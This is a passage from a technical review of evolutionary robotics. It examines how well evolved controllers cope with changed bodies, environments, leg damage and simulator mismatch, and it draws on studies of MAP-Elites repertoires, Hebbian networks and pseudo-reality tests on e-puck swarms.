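1. In each generation, test the population on one body from the set and use the scores for selection.
2. Test the best controller of that generation on every body in the set, and keep it if its average is the highest so far.
3. If the best controller stops improving for a fixed number of generations, remove the bodies on which its score is more than one standard deviation below its average.
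4. Continue with the remaining bodies, then start again with random networks for the bodies that were removed.

Triebold and Yaman used four simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart and walking with the two-legged BipedalWalker, the two-legged Walker2D and the four-legged Ant. They ran each combination of task and set size 30 times and compared the results with specialists evolved on the default body alone. The table gives average scores for the default body and median scores for a wide range of bodies, many outside the training set. Higher scores are better.

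| Task and test bodies | Evolved on 1 body | Evolved on 64 bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, default body | 1,482 | 562 |
| Ant, wide range | 132 | 1,507 |
| Walker2D, default body | 2,420 | 843 |
| Walker2D, wide range | 203 | 729 |
| BipedalWalker, wide range | −9 | 140 |
| Cart and pole, wide range | 420 | 765 |

Evolving a controller on many bodies helps it on unfamiliar ones. For the Ant, it raised the number of bodies on which the controller reached a score of 1,800 from 14 to 112. But performance on the default body fell by 62% for the Ant and 65% for Walker2D, and these generalist controllers also did significantly worse on BipedalWalker's default body. The loss was negligible only in the easy cart-and-pole task.

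Part of this loss may come from a lack of training time. All runs had the same limit of 5,000 generations, which the specialist could use on one body. Divided among 64 bodies, that is about 78 generations each. The figures therefore measure the loss from generality at this limit, and a longer run might reduce it.

Scores are also hard to compare across bodies, because longer legs take longer steps and so can earn the Ant and Walker2D more points. This explains how the Ant generalists could score more on the wide range of bodies than the specialists scored on their own body. The generalists' relative fitness would be about 2.7, but this is weak evidence of robustness. Since the procedure keeps the controller with the best average, it also gives most weight to the bodies that can earn the most points. Triebold and Yaman suggest scaling the scores to correct for body size. The fairest comparison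 would be with a specialist for every body, but they evolved specialists only for the default one, so it is unknown how much performance the generalists lose on the others.

A controller's tolerance can differ sharply between two parameters. In one example, the pole-balancing specialist failed with poles longer than 0.4 but worked over a wide range of pole masses, so a test that varied only mass would have made it look very robust.

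With 64 training bodies, the procedure ended with one controller for the cart and pole, but with an average of 2.5 for BipedalWalker, 2.3 for the Ant and 3.1 for Walker2D. Having to choose among several controllers makes a robot adaptive rather than robust. Walker2D was the hardest case, as its controllers reached the required score on fewer than 30 bodies even after evolution on 64.

The order of the bodies mattered too. In the cart-and-pole and BipedalWalker tasks, moving through the grid in order gave better results on new bodies than choosing bodies at random or taking a random walk through the grid. A random walk with large steps did worst. Triebold and Yaman think the ordered schedule is easier to learn from because successive bodies differ only slightly. Barba and colleagues also found that the order has a significant effect, and that drawing body measurements from a continuous range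 gives more robust controllers than using a fixed set of 36 bodies.

Neither experiment changed the ground or gravity. The bodies also stayed symmetrical because both legs of a walker changed together, so the results do not extend to a robot with one damaged leg.

### From varied bodies to changed worlds

If a new environment changes the effects of commands and the sensor readings in the same way as a familiar change of body, practice with that body should help. A block sliding across a floor gives a simple example. If the motor pushes it with force u, its acceleration is

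a = u/m − μg,

where m is its mass, μ the friction coefficient and g gravity. Halving the mass has exactly the same effect as doubling the motor force, for every command. Practice with heavy blocks is therefore also practice with weak motors. But no single change of mass reproduces a change of friction for every command, so a controller could master blocks of all weights and still fail on ice.

Robots with springs and legs are more complicated, but different physical changes can still have similar effects on them. When Benureau and Tani increased gravity over the generations instead of body mass, the effect on the final gaits was very similar. In both cases, the young robots had strong muscles for their weight. This result concerns the search for good gaits and doesn't show whether training with one change makes a finished controller robust to the other.

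Hein and Bongard (2026), in *Environmental resilience via morphological diversity within machines*, directly tested whether diversity in bodies leads to resilience to changes in environment. They began with 100 simulated components, each a small robot with its own neural network and its own body of 11 point masses and 21 springs. An evolutionary algorithm selected bodies that were both fast and unusual, while gradient descent trained the networks and adjusted the positions of the masses. Every component learned to move to the right on flat ground.

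They then joined the components in pairs. Each connector consisted of five springs controlled by another neural network, which they trained by gradient descent to make the pair move to the right. The components' own networks did not change. They trained one connector on 100 different pairs in each of 100 rounds, so it had to work with many different bodies, although always on the same flat ground.

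Hein and Bongard tested eight types of collective, which differed in whether the connector's springs were weak or strong, whether it trained on pairs of identical or different components, and whether it joined identical or different components in the test. They trained ten connectors for each combination of spring strength and type of training pair, 40 in all, and tested them without further learning in 12 new environments. Six of these had a different ground shape: a rising slope, a falling slope, a step up, a step down, a gap and an obstacle. The others were ice, sticky ground, sand, wind, a treadmill and low gravity.

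On their own, the components moved almost four body lengths on flat ground, but just over two on average in the new environments. All eight types of collective also lost distance. Those with weak connectors that joined different components in both training and testing lost the least. They did best in most of the 12 environments, while collectives with strong connectors did poorly.

Comparing collectives with single components reveals little about the effect of training, because a joined pair is a different machine and moved farther even on flat ground. It is more useful to compare weak connectors that were trained differently. On flat ground, connectors trained on different components lost little performance when they joined identical ones, which they had never done in training. Connectors trained on identical components could not make use of differences between components.

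Hein and Bongard propose that differences between components train the connector to handle disturbances. Two different bodies push and pull each other in many ways, and the connector learns to restore forward movement. When wind or a slope later disturbs the pair, the disturbance often resembles one from training. The connectors altered the movement of the slower component more than that of the faster one, and this difference was larger after training on diverse pairs, so the collective was not simply relying on one component being suited to the new environment.

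To test the idea of familiarity, Hein and Bongard recorded the internal states of the connectors' networks and counted how many occurred both in training and in each new environment. The table shows the shares calculated from their counts for the six environments that did not change the shape of the ground.

| Environment | Familiar states after training on different components | Familiar states after training on identical components |
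|---|---|---|
| Low gravity | 58% | 42% |
| Wind | 88% | 73% |
| Ice | 92% | 91% |
| Treadmill | 92% | 92% |
| Sticky ground | 90% | 91% |
| Sand | 88% | 89% |

Training on different components made the states in low gravity and wind much more familiar to the connector. It made no such difference on the treadmill, sticky ground or sand, where about 90% of the states were familiar to both kinds of connector. Among the six ground shapes, it raised familiarity by 9 percentage points on the falling slope and by 1 to 3 points on the others. Familiarity may therefore explain much of the benefit in some environments and little in others. The counts are correlational, because Hein and Bongard did not change familiarity while keeping the connector's other abilities the same.

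The advantage of diversity grew in collectives of five, ten and twenty components built from the trained connectors, again without further training. However, the diverse collectives had connectors trained on different components and the uniform ones had connectors trained on identical components, so the comparison does not separate the effect of training from the effect of having varied parts.

In some environments, the diverse collectives outperformed collectives whose connectors had trained only in that environment. These specialists are a weak baseline because training adjusted only their connectors, and their components kept the gaits they had learned on flat ground. Retraining the whole machine might have produced a much better specialist.

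The 12 environments were hand-picked and each had only one level of severity, so the results do not show how performance falls as conditions get worse. The low-gravity test made an extreme change to gravity, from 4.8 to 0.25, but also reduced damping from 15 to 5, so its effect is not due to gravity alone. The two friction tests are hard to interpret because the stated friction values are 1.5 for ice, 1.0 for the training ground and 0.85 for sticky ground. If these are ordinary friction coefficients, the order is the reverse of what the names suggest.

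All the tests took place in one idealized simulator, and the only task was moving to the right. Hein and Bongard also did not test connectors that had practised with random pushes or varied terrain instead of varied components. The experiment therefore supports the claim that varied bodies can prepare a machine for some changed environments, but it does not show that they do so better than direct practice with disturbances.

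## Tests in which controllers are chosen or adjust after the change

A generalist controller stays the same when the robot's body or the slope changes. A robot can instead store many controllers and switch to another after the change, or run a network whose connections keep changing while it walks. Both approaches can keep a robot moving after changes that make an ordinary controller fail. Their scores are harder to interpret, though, because some don't account for a long search for the right controller.

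### How MAP-Elites fills a repertoire

MAP-Elites mutates copies of stored controllers and keeps the best one it has found in each behavioural cell. In Chalumeau and colleagues' version, every controller is a neural network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, and foot contacts again describe the behaviour of walking robots.

A regular grid would need many more cells for a robot with four feet than for one with two. To avoid this, Chalumeau and colleagues spread 1,024 centre points evenly over the possible behaviours and assign each controller to the nearest one. They process 1,000 controllers at a time and change the copies with the formula

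x′ = x₁ + σ₁ε + σ₂u(x₂ − x₁).

Here x₁ and x₂ are the weights of two stored controllers, ε is a list of independent random numbers, and u is a single random number. The term with ε changes every weight a little. The last term moves the copy along the line between the two controllers, so weights that are the same in both stay nearly unchanged.

Controllers compete only within their cell, so a slow hopping gait survives as long as no faster gait uses the feet in the same way. An ordinary evolutionary algorithm would soon replace it with a faster walk. If a leg later loses power, the hopping gait may be the best one available.

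Random changes improve large networks slowly, so the variant PGA-MAP-Elites applies them to only half of the copies. To adjust the other half, it trains an additional network, the critic, to predict how much reward will follow a motor command, then shifts each controller's weights in the direction that should increase this prediction. Another variant, AURORA, trains a network to compress recordings of the robot's movement into five numbers, and uses these to describe behaviour instead of the hand-chosen foot contacts. PGA-AURORA combines the two variants.

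### Eight methods under changed gravity and motor strength

Chalumeau and colleagues compared these four algorithms with four reinforcement learning methods. Each reinforcement learning method trains a single network with an extra input that selects one of five "skills", and gives a bonus for making the skills different from one another. In the two methods based on DIAYN, the bonus is high when a second network can identify the skill from the robot's state. In the two based on DADS, it is high when the skill makes the robot's next state predictable. One DIAYN method and one DADS method always add the bonus to the walking reward. The other two, which use SMERL, add it only in trials whose reward comes within 10% of a target level.

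Every method trained for two hours on the same type of graphics card, with five independent runs per task. In those two hours, MAP-Elites simulated about 1.6 billion time steps on average and PGA-MAP-Elites 180 million, while the reinforcement learning methods simulated 10 million or fewer. The result could be very different if each step took place on a physical robot.

The researchers trained three simulated robots (the four-legged Ant, a two-legged walker and HalfCheetah) with normal physics, then changed one parameter at a time without further training. They tried 20 values of gravity, the lowest a quarter of normal. Separately, they multiplied the strength of all the motors in one leg by 20 factors between 0, which disables the leg, and 4.5, which makes it swing much faster. For each new setting, they tested all of a method's controllers or skills 100 times each and kept the one with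 the highest median score.

When the parameter changed by less than 50%, PGA-MAP-Elites and PGA-AURORA performed about as well as reinforcement learning, while MAP-Elites and AURORA did worse in every task. But an evolutionary method had the best score in 10 of the 12 most extreme cases, which are the two ends of each range for each robot. With gravity divided by four, PGA-MAP-Elites lost at most 40% of its fitness, while the reinforcement learning methods lost at least 60%. Some methods exceeded their nominal scores when gravity was weak or the motors were strong.

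The advantage is partly due to the number of controllers available from each method. The experimenter can choose from 1,024 controllers in a full repertoire, but from only five skills with a reinforcement learning method. Among a thousand different gaits, one is more likely to suit weak gravity. Picking the best score also favours the larger set by chance, but this explains little of the advantage. If single trials have a standard deviation of σ, the median of 100 trials has a standard error of about 0.13σ, so the best of 1,024 equally good controllers would be overrated by about 0.4σ and the best of five by about 0.15σ. The experiment therefore shows the value of a large and varied collection, but it doesn't show that each evolved controller is more robust than one trained by reinforcement learning.

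Variety also mattered among the reinforcement learning methods. On the Ant, the DIAYN version of SMERL beat the version that always adds the diversity bonus by more than 20% when motor strength changed by less than 25%. SMERL keeps its skills close to the best known performance, which helps when conditions are similar to those in training. When motor strength changed by more than 60%, the other version did better with weakened motors and equally well with strengthened ones. A designer who expects a leg to fail completely would accept slower gaits to get more variety, rather than the few excellent gaits that suit small faults.

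### Relative and absolute scores for the Ant

Plain MAP-Elites keeps the largest share of its fitness on the Ant when gravity changes. It loses at most 20% anywhere in the gravity range, whereas most methods lose at least 70% at the extremes. But its best controller has a median fitness of only 425 at normal gravity, compared with 1,450 to 1,710 for the strongest methods. The table combines these scores with the reported losses at a quarter of normal gravity.

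| Method | Nominal fitness | Loss at quarter gravity | Implied fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMERL with DIAYN | 1,710 | at least 60% | at most 684 |
| PGA-MAP-Elites | 1,450 | at most 40% | at least 870 |
| MAP-Elites | 425 | at most 20% | at least 340 |

The implied scores are approximate because they come from applying percentages to medians over five runs, but they show why a ratio alone can mislead. SMERL would have to lose 80% of its fitness to fall to 340. After a loss of exactly 70%, it would still score 513, more than MAP-Elites scores under normal gravity. MAP-Elites' slow gaits may lose little fitness because they depend less on precise timing, but the experiment did not test this.

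At quarter gravity, PGA-MAP-Elites keeps a larger share of its fitness than SMERL and also scores higher, although it scored lower under normal gravity. This change in ranking is better evidence for the evolutionary method than its smaller percentage loss.

### The best of a repertoire and the robustness of one controller

All these scores come from choosing a controller after the change. They measure the best fitness in the repertoire C under parameters p,

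B(p) = max F(c, p), for c in C,

and the controller that achieves it can be a different one at every p. For any repertoire and any range of settings, the following inequality holds:

max over c of [min over p of F(c, p)] ≤ min over p of [max over c of F(c, p)].

A robot that always finds the right controller for the current conditions can have a much higher worst-case fitness than a robot that uses only the most robust single controller. Suppose one gait scores 900 in weak gravity and 100 in strong gravity, and a second gait does the reverse. A robot that always picks the better gait scores 900 in both conditions, while a robot limited to either gait scores 100 in one of them.

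B(p) also never falls when a controller is added to the repertoire. Adding a thousand useless gaits would leave the curve unchanged, although it would make the right gait harder to find. B(p) can therefore be high even when nearly every controller in the repertoire fails.

Hedayatian and Nikolaidis describe such a case. Their algorithm, AutoQD, describes a controller by the states it visits and the commands it gives there. It converts each state-command pair into 100 numbers using randomly chosen cosine functions, then averages these over the trial, giving early steps more weight. It compresses the result to a few numbers that describe the controller's behaviour, so controllers that visit similar states and give similar commands get similar numbers. An evolutionary search based on CMA-ES then fills the cells.

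AutoQD and five other methods were trained on the simulated BipedalWalker, then tested with the friction or the robot's mass scaled. DvD-ES evolves ten controllers together for both reward and diversity, and SMERL had ten skills in this experiment. The first column gives the best nominal score, averaged over three runs. The next two give the area under the curve of each method's best score against friction or mass, and the last gives the friction area divided by the nominal score.

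| Method | Best nominal score | Friction area | Mass area | Friction area / nominal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoQD | 239 | 1,430 | 296 | 6.0 |
| AURORA | 254 | 1,309 | 261 | 5.2 |
| AURORA, whole trajectories | 251 | 1,226 | 272 | 4.9 |
| DvD-ES | 196 | 1,204 | 114 | 6.1 |
| SMERL | 191 | 496 | 71 | 2.6 |
| Foot-contact repertoire | 7 | 30 | 13 | 4.4 |

AutoQD has the largest area for both parameters, even though two other methods have slightly better nominal scores. The foot-contact repertoire has a tiny area because it never learned to walk well, so its result is weak evidence about the effects of friction or mass. Dividing each area by the method's nominal score gives DvD-ES and AutoQD about the same ratio for friction, but AutoQD's ratio for mass is about twice as high. These ratios are rough because the nominal scores are averages over several runs, while the areas have no margin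 of error across runs.

After the changes, AutoQD's controllers generally have a lower mean score than those of DvD-ES, and Hedayatian and Nikolaidis infer that many of AutoQD's controllers fail to adapt. They consider this normal because they want some controllers in a collection to cope very well and do not expect all of them to. However, AutoQD's mean score was already −33 under normal physics, compared with 182 for DvD-ES. Many of its controllers walked poorly before the changes, so the low mean afterwards is weak evidence that they are fragile.

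An experimenter could separate these effects by reporting three scores from the same repertoire: the score of the best nominal controller kept in place after the change, the best score found within a stated number of trials, and the best score after testing every controller. Only the first measures the robustness of a single controller. Reporting it would need no extra tests in an experiment like that of Chalumeau and colleagues, who had to test every controller anyway.

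### How many trials a replacement gait costs

Testing 1,024 controllers 100 times each takes 102,400 trials for every new setting. A simulator can run them in parallel, but a physical robot that needed eight seconds per trial would take more than nine days to run them. Cully and colleagues reduced the search to about eight trials on a damaged six-legged robot.

Their repertoires contain about 13,000 gaits each, evolved in a simulation of the undamaged robot. When performance drops, the robot treats the simulated speeds as uncertain predictions. A statistical model called a Gaussian process then updates these predictions from the trials on the real robot. Gaits with similar foot contacts probably suffer in similar ways, so one slow trial also lowers the predictions for neighbouring gaits. For each gait x, the model gives a predicted speed μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x), and the robot next tries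 the gait with the highest value of

μ(x) + κσ(x),

where κ sets how much the search favours gaits it knows little about. The robot stops when it measures a speed above 90% of the best remaining prediction.

In each of six conditions, Cully and colleagues ran five searches with each of eight independently evolved repertoires, 240 searches in total. For comparison, they ran a fixed, standard hand-designed gait. The table gives median speeds in metres per second for the gaits the searches found.

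| Condition | Hand-designed gait | Gait found by search | Share of undamaged speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 | 100% |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 | 75% |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 | 69% |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 | 66% |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 | 53% |
| Makeshift repair of one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 | 94% |

In the four conditions with unrepaired damage, the median search took 8 trials and 66 seconds. The slowest 5% took at least 16 trials or 134 seconds. Even the undamaged robot needed a median of 3 trials, so the gait that looked fastest in simulation was usually not good enough in reality. The reality gap therefore accounts for some of the trials.

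The eight trials find a satisfactory gait, but it may not be the fastest in the repertoire, because each disappointing trial lowers the predicted speeds and with them the speed a gait must reach for the robot to stop searching. The hand-designed gait is also a weak baseline for measuring robustness, because it was not evolved for speed or for damage. A comparison with the fastest evolved gait, left unchanged after the damage, would show more directly how much the search helps.

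The search works because the repertoire holds gaits that depend on different legs. After the robot lost its middle left leg, the gaits that were still fast were among those that had hardly used that leg. Cully and colleagues obtained similar results with other behavioural features, including six drawn at random from a list of 63, which suggests that designers do not need to anticipate damage when they choose the features. Without the repertoire, the same kind of statistical search, applied directly to the 36 numbers that define a gait, found no working controller.

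The method also worked on a robotic arm with eight joints, in 14 damage conditions. The arm usually needed fewer than ten trials and less than 30 seconds to recover its ability to drop a ball into a bin.

### Networks that change their own connections

A robot can also adjust without trying out separate controllers. In a network with Hebbian learning, each connection changes while the robot moves, according to the activity of the two neurons it joins. In the simplest rule, a connection grows stronger when both neurons are active together. Evolution selects the learning rules, and the connection strengths develop anew in every trial. The learning uses no performance score, so the network can adjust even when the robot cannot measure its own performance.

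Urzelai and Floreano, in *Evolutionary Robotics* (2000), tested this on a Khepera, the type of wheeled robot that Jakobi used. The robot had to switch on a lamp at one end of an arena by driving to a black area at the other end, then go to the lamp and stay there. Its fitness was the share of a 50-second trial that it spent under the lit lamp. The controller was a network of 12 neurons with all 144 possible connections, so even the version with fixed weights had internal feedback and could retain information.

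In the learning networks, evolution chose one of four Hebbian rules and a learning rate for each neuron, and the weights started at random values. In the fixed networks, evolution chose every weight directly. A third group used evolved weights with random noise added at every step, to check whether variability alone would have the same effect as learning. All three groups evolved in simulation, where the best learning networks reached a fitness of about 0.6 and the best fixed ones about 0.5.

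On the physical Khepera, the learning networks lost significantly less fitness than the fixed ones. Some learning networks circled the lamp without stopping, while the fixed ones often got stuck against walls or failed to approach the light efficiently. Urzelai and Floreano attribute these failures to differences between the simulated and real sensors.

They then moved the same controllers to the Koala, a larger, six-wheeled robot with longer-range infrared sensors. The learning networks did about as well as they had on the physical Khepera, while the fixed networks' performance dropped significantly more. In the examples shown, a learning network averaged 0.32 over ten trials on the Koala and a fixed one averaged 0.07. The noisy networks' performance didn't drop in either move, but only because they wandered at random and performed badly everywhere.

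Two other differences between the groups could have contributed. The learning networks had 60-bit genomes, while the fixed networks had 720-bit genomes because they never solved the task reliably with the shorter one. If overly flexible controllers adapt too closely to their simulator, as the overfitting account holds, the shorter genome alone might have helped. The second difference is that the learning robots drove straight to the switch and then to the lamp, whereas the fixed ones followed looping paths that depended on the arena's geometry. A fixed network that drove straight might also have transferred better.

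Flotzinger repeated related experiments in a 1996 dissertation and raised another objection, suggesting that learning connections might work no better than fixed ones set to their average strengths. Urzelai and Floreano respond that in their control experiments, the networks changed their connections in ways that helped them perform the task.

### Hebbian learning after leg damage

Najarro and Risi (2020), in *Meta-Learning through Hebbian Plasticity in Random Networks*, gave each connection its own rule. If x is the activity of the sending neuron and y that of the receiving one, the weight changes at every time step by

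Δw = η(Axy + Bx + Cy + D).

Evolution sets the five numbers η, A, B, C and D for each connection. The simulated Ant's network has 12,288 connections and therefore 61,440 evolved numbers, five times as many as it would have with fixed weights.

During evolution, fitness was the average distance walked by two bodies, one intact and one with a damaged right front leg. Najarro and Risi then damaged the left front leg instead. The table gives average distances over 100 trials for the best networks from a single evolutionary run.

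| Body | In training? | Hebbian network | Fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | yes | 1,051 | 1,604 |
| Right front leg damaged | yes | 1,019 | 1,431 |
| Left front leg damaged | no | 452 | 68 |

On the unfamiliar body, the Hebbian network walked 43% as far as it had on the intact body, and the fixed network walked 4% as far. But the fixed network walked 53% farther than the Hebbian network on the intact body and 40% farther on the familiar damaged one. Fixed weights would therefore work better for a robot that only ever used those two bodies.

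No fixed network handled the new damage in any run. Some Hebbian networks did, but their performance varied widely. Najarro and Risi suspect that reliable success would require training on many kinds of damage. Their table reports the best result for each body, so it shows what learning rules can achieve rather than what an average run produces.

When the researchers stopped the learning partway through a trial, they found that 30 to 80 time steps were enough to turn random weights into a good gait. The robot therefore needs no separate trials to adjust, though it moves clumsily for a short time at the start of the first trial.

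The fixed network in this comparison had no internal feedback and computed each command from the current sensor readings alone, so earlier readings could not be used to identify which leg was failing. The Hebbian network may have performed better because it had some form of memory, rather than because it stored that memory by changing its connections.

Leung, Haomachai and colleagues (2025), in *Bio-Inspired Plastic Neural Networks*, compared Hebbian networks with an LSTM, which has memory, and an ordinary network with fixed weights. They evolved the controllers for a six-legged robot with 18 joints, without varying the simulator's friction, mass or terrain. The Hebbian network had 21,760 evolved parameters and the LSTM had 22,686. The LSTM did slightly better than the others in simulation. On the physical robot, the fastest Hebbian network walked at about 7 cm per second, while the LSTM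 and the fixed-weight network barely moved in 20 seconds.

This result makes it less likely that just any form of memory would have been enough, but the test covered only the three best controllers of each type. The LSTM could also store only 120 changing numbers, while the Hebbian network had 4,352 changing weights. Leung and colleagues propose that this difference explains the result.

They also evolved a Hebbian network for a four-legged, gecko-like robot. The physical robot walked at about 12 cm per second on flat ground. In conditions the network had not evolved for, the robot slowed to about 6 cm per second on uneven blocks, 5 with one leg locked and 4 with both front legs locked. Without a fixed-weight network on the same robot for comparison, there is no way to tell from these speeds how much the learning contributed.

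### Whether the changing weights learn anything

The weights of a Hebbian network can change even when there is nothing new to adapt to. In *Hebbian Attractor Networks for Robot Locomotion*, Dittrich, van Diggelen and Floreano (2026) recorded the weights of networks that controlled simulated robots under normal physics. Without a limit, the weights grew indefinitely. Dividing each layer's weights by the largest one after every update kept them bounded, but they oscillated in time with the robot's movements. When the researchers also updated the weights only every fourth time step, using neuron activity averaged over ten steps, the weights usually settled after a brief initial change.

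They then switched off the weight updates while HalfCheetah was running. The reward fell sharply for the network with oscillating weights and only slightly for the one whose weights had settled. The oscillation therefore helped produce the gait. The settled network behaved more like one that calibrates itself at the start and then keeps its weights, as Najarro and Risi had expected theirs to do.

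A network whose weights oscillate can still respond to changed conditions. In Leung and colleagues' six-legged robot, the weights cycled while the robot walked, stopped when someone lifted it off the ground, and resumed when its feet touched down. But this resembles an ordinary response to sensory feedback, which a network with fixed weights and internal feedback can also produce.

Learning rules can also raise performance when nothing has changed, so a higher score after a change may reflect a gait that was better from the beginning. On HalfCheetah under normal physics, the network with settling weights scored 7,394 on average, compared with 4,455 for an evolved memory network with fixed weights. On Hopper and Walker2D, the same network had no advantage over the best fixed-weight networks.

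In *Evolving Adaptive Neural Networks with and without Adaptive Synapses*, Stanley, Bryant and Miikkulainen (2003) used NEAT to evolve networks with fixed weights and networks with Hebbian learning rules for a foraging task. The robot had to discover whether the items around it were food or poison. The fixed-weight networks, which used internal feedback as memory, solved the task faster and more reliably than the Hebbian ones. The task changed the value of the items but not the robot's physics, so the result doesn't show which kind of network copes better with a damaged leg. An experimenter could test this by repeating Najarro and Risi's leg-damage test with a fixed-weight network that has internal feedback, evolved on the same two bodies with the same number of evaluations.

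## Tests that move controllers from one simulator to another

A controller that works in simulation may fail on a robot for two reasons. Reality may be more complex than the simulator, or the controller may fit its own simulator so closely that it would fail in any other, even one no more complex. A more accurate simulator would help in the first case, and a less specialized controller would help in the second.

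Tests on a physical robot cannot separate the two explanations, because reality is always both different from the simulator and more complex. Ligot and Birattari (2018), in *On Mimicking the Effects of the Reality Gap with Simulation-Only Experiments*, therefore replaced the robot with a second simulation model, called a pseudo-reality, which they used to test the controller but not to design it.

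### Two models that differ only in noise

The experiments use swarms of 20 e-pucks, two-wheeled robots about 7 cm across. An e-puck senses nearby obstacles, light, the shade of the floor, and the number and direction of other robots within about 70 cm. Ligot and Birattari designed controllers on model A and used model B as the pseudo-reality. The models differ only in the size of the random errors in the sensors and motors. The last column gives the ranges from which they later drew more models at random.

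| Source of error | Model A | Model B | Random models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel speed (standard deviation) | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 to 0.20 |
| Proximity sensors (largest error) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 to 0.10 |
| Light sensors (largest error) | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0 to 1.50 |
| Ground sensors (largest error) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 to 0.10 |
| Chance of failing to locate a neighbour | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.70 to 1.00 |

The wheels in model B are three times as noisy. Light readings run from 0 to 1, so an error of up to 0.90 is nearly as large as the whole range. A robot locates a neighbour on 10% of attempts instead of 15%. Gravity, friction, mass and the shape of the robot stay the same, so the mismatch is only in sensing and actuation. Ligot and Birattari chose to vary noise because their simulator, ARGoS, reads the noise levels from a settings file, whereas other changes might have required rewriting the program.

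### Neural and modular controllers

The experiments compare two ways of producing a controller. The first, EvoStick, is a plain form of neuroevolution. Its network connects 24 sensor inputs and one constant input directly to the two wheel speeds, so it has 50 weights. In each generation, EvoStick tests 100 networks ten times each, keeps the best 20 and fills the other 80 places with mutated copies of them.

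The modular methods all belong to the AutoMoDe family, which assembles controllers from ready-made behaviours and switching conditions. The first version, Vanilla, has six of each. It combines them into a probabilistic finite-state machine, in which the robot runs one behaviour until a condition triggers a switch to another. A machine for collecting food might make the robot explore until it reaches black floor, head for the light until it reaches white floor, and then explore again. Each machine can have up to four behaviours, with up to four transitions out of each.

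Chocolate uses the same modules as Vanilla but has a better search algorithm. Maple arranges the modules in a behaviour tree, another way of deciding which behaviour runs when. Arlequin replaces the six hand-written behaviours with neural networks that EvoStick evolved.

On the bias-variance account, modular controllers should transfer better because they are less flexible. But EvoStick's networks are tiny, so their flexibility doesn't come from having many weights. The important difference may be that in EvoStick every sensor reading affects the wheels at every step. If the light sensors become noisier, the noise reaches the wheels immediately, even in a task with no light source. In a modular controller, light readings can affect movement only through a behaviour that uses them.

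### One chosen model, then many random ones

Ligot and Birattari found model B by trial and error. They looked for the simplest change to model A that would reproduce a rank inversion observed by Francesca and colleagues, and stopped at the first model that did. Francesca and colleagues had designed controllers on model A with EvoStick and Vanilla and run them on 20 physical e-pucks. EvoStick did better in simulation, but Vanilla did better on the robots.

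In the first task, foraging, the robots travel between two black food sources and a white nest with a light behind it, and the score is the number of items they bring back. In the second, aggregation, the swarm has to gather on one of two black areas, and the score is the share of robots on the more crowded area at the end.

*Simulation-only experiments to mimic the effects of the reality gap* (Ligot and Birattari, 2020) is the full version of the study. Its first experiment used EvoStick, Vanilla and Chocolate to design controllers on models A and B, then tested each controller on both models. The controllers designed on B serve as specialists for measuring how much of a loss is due to the extra noise itself. If B were merely the more complex model, controllers designed on it should also perform well on A.

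The foraging controllers that EvoStick evolved in model A scored significantly lower in model B (p ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁶⁷), though the p-value does not measure the size of the loss. Ligot and Birattari conclude that performance can fall even when the second model is no more complex than the first. Two models with equally simple physics also produced a rank inversion.

The researchers had searched for a model that produced this effect, so the first experiment shows that the effect is possible but not that it is common. The second experiment therefore tested controllers from EvoStick and Chocolate on many models drawn at random from the ranges in the table. The results agreed with those of the first experiment, so the effect does not depend on the one model the researchers had picked.

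Drawing models at random does not remove all of the selection, because Ligot and Birattari had also tuned the ranges to imitate the known result. The ranges are skewed towards more noise, too, as a random model has noisier light sensors than model A in 97% of cases and noisier wheels in 75%. For the other three parameters, the odds are even.

### Predicting the scores of physical robots

In 2022, Ligot and Birattari tested whether a pseudo-reality predicts how controllers perform on physical robots. They collected 1,021 controllers from seven earlier studies, along with their scores on physical e-pucks. The controllers came from 18 design methods, all of which had used model A, and covered 45 tasks. Neuroevolution had produced 49% of the controllers and modular methods 38%. Human experts had designed most of the rest.

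The researchers ran every controller in simulation and treated its score as a prediction of its real score. They compared three kinds of prediction by squared relative error, the share of pairs in the right order, and regret, all introduced earlier.

| Model used for the prediction | Median error | Pairs in the right order | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design model (A) | 1.0 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
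| Chosen pseudo-reality (B) | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| One random model | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.24 |

An error of 1.0 means that the prediction missed by as much as the real score itself, for instance by being twice as high. An error of 0.26 means a miss of about 51%, and 0.41 a miss of about 64%. Both kinds of pseudo-reality were significantly better than the design model on all three measures, but all of them ranked controllers poorly. The usual practice of comparing controllers on the model that produced them ordered slightly fewer than half of the pairs correctly, and even model B ordered only 54% correctly.

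The size of the error depended mostly on how the controller had come about.

| Median error | Neuroevolution | Modular methods | Human designers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design model (A) | almost 26 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Chosen pseudo-reality (B) | 1.0 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| One random model | 1.58 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

If the design model's predictions were too high, an error of 26 means the typical evolved network scored about a sixth as much on the robots as in simulation, a normalized drop of about 0.84. By the same calculation, an error of 0.10 is a drop of about 0.24. The simulator therefore predicted the performance of modular and hand-written controllers fairly well and that of evolved networks very badly, although all three families ran on the same robots.

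Model B's smaller error is weaker evidence for the pseudo-reality than it looks. The extra noise tends to lower the predicted scores, and the original predictions for evolved networks were far too high, so almost any model that lowered them would have reduced the error. Ranking is a stricter test, since lowering all scores by the same proportion would not change the order. The data also include the two tasks and some of the methods used to choose model B, but most of the tasks and methods were not used for that, so the improvement is not just a result of how the model was chosen.

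### Designing controllers on the second model

Model B might predict real scores better because it is closer to reality. In that case, controllers designed on it should do better on physical robots. Ligot and Birattari tested this with EvoStick and Chocolate on foraging and aggregation. They ran each method ten times for each task and design model, which gave 80 controllers. They then tested each controller once on 20 physical e-pucks. The table gives the mean normalized drop in score from the design model to the robots, with 95% confidence intervals.

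| Method | Designed on model A | Designed on model B |
|---|---|---|
| EvoStick | 0.81 (0.74 to 0.88) | 0.86 (0.80 to 0.92) |
| Chocolate | 0.29 (0.20 to 0.38) | 0.25 (0.13 to 0.37) |

Changing the design model made no clear difference to either method. The drops alone are not enough to show this, because each is relative to the score on a different model, but controllers designed on model B also had no better absolute scores on the robots. The loss depended on the design method, and EvoStick lost about three times as large a share of its performance as Chocolate with either model.

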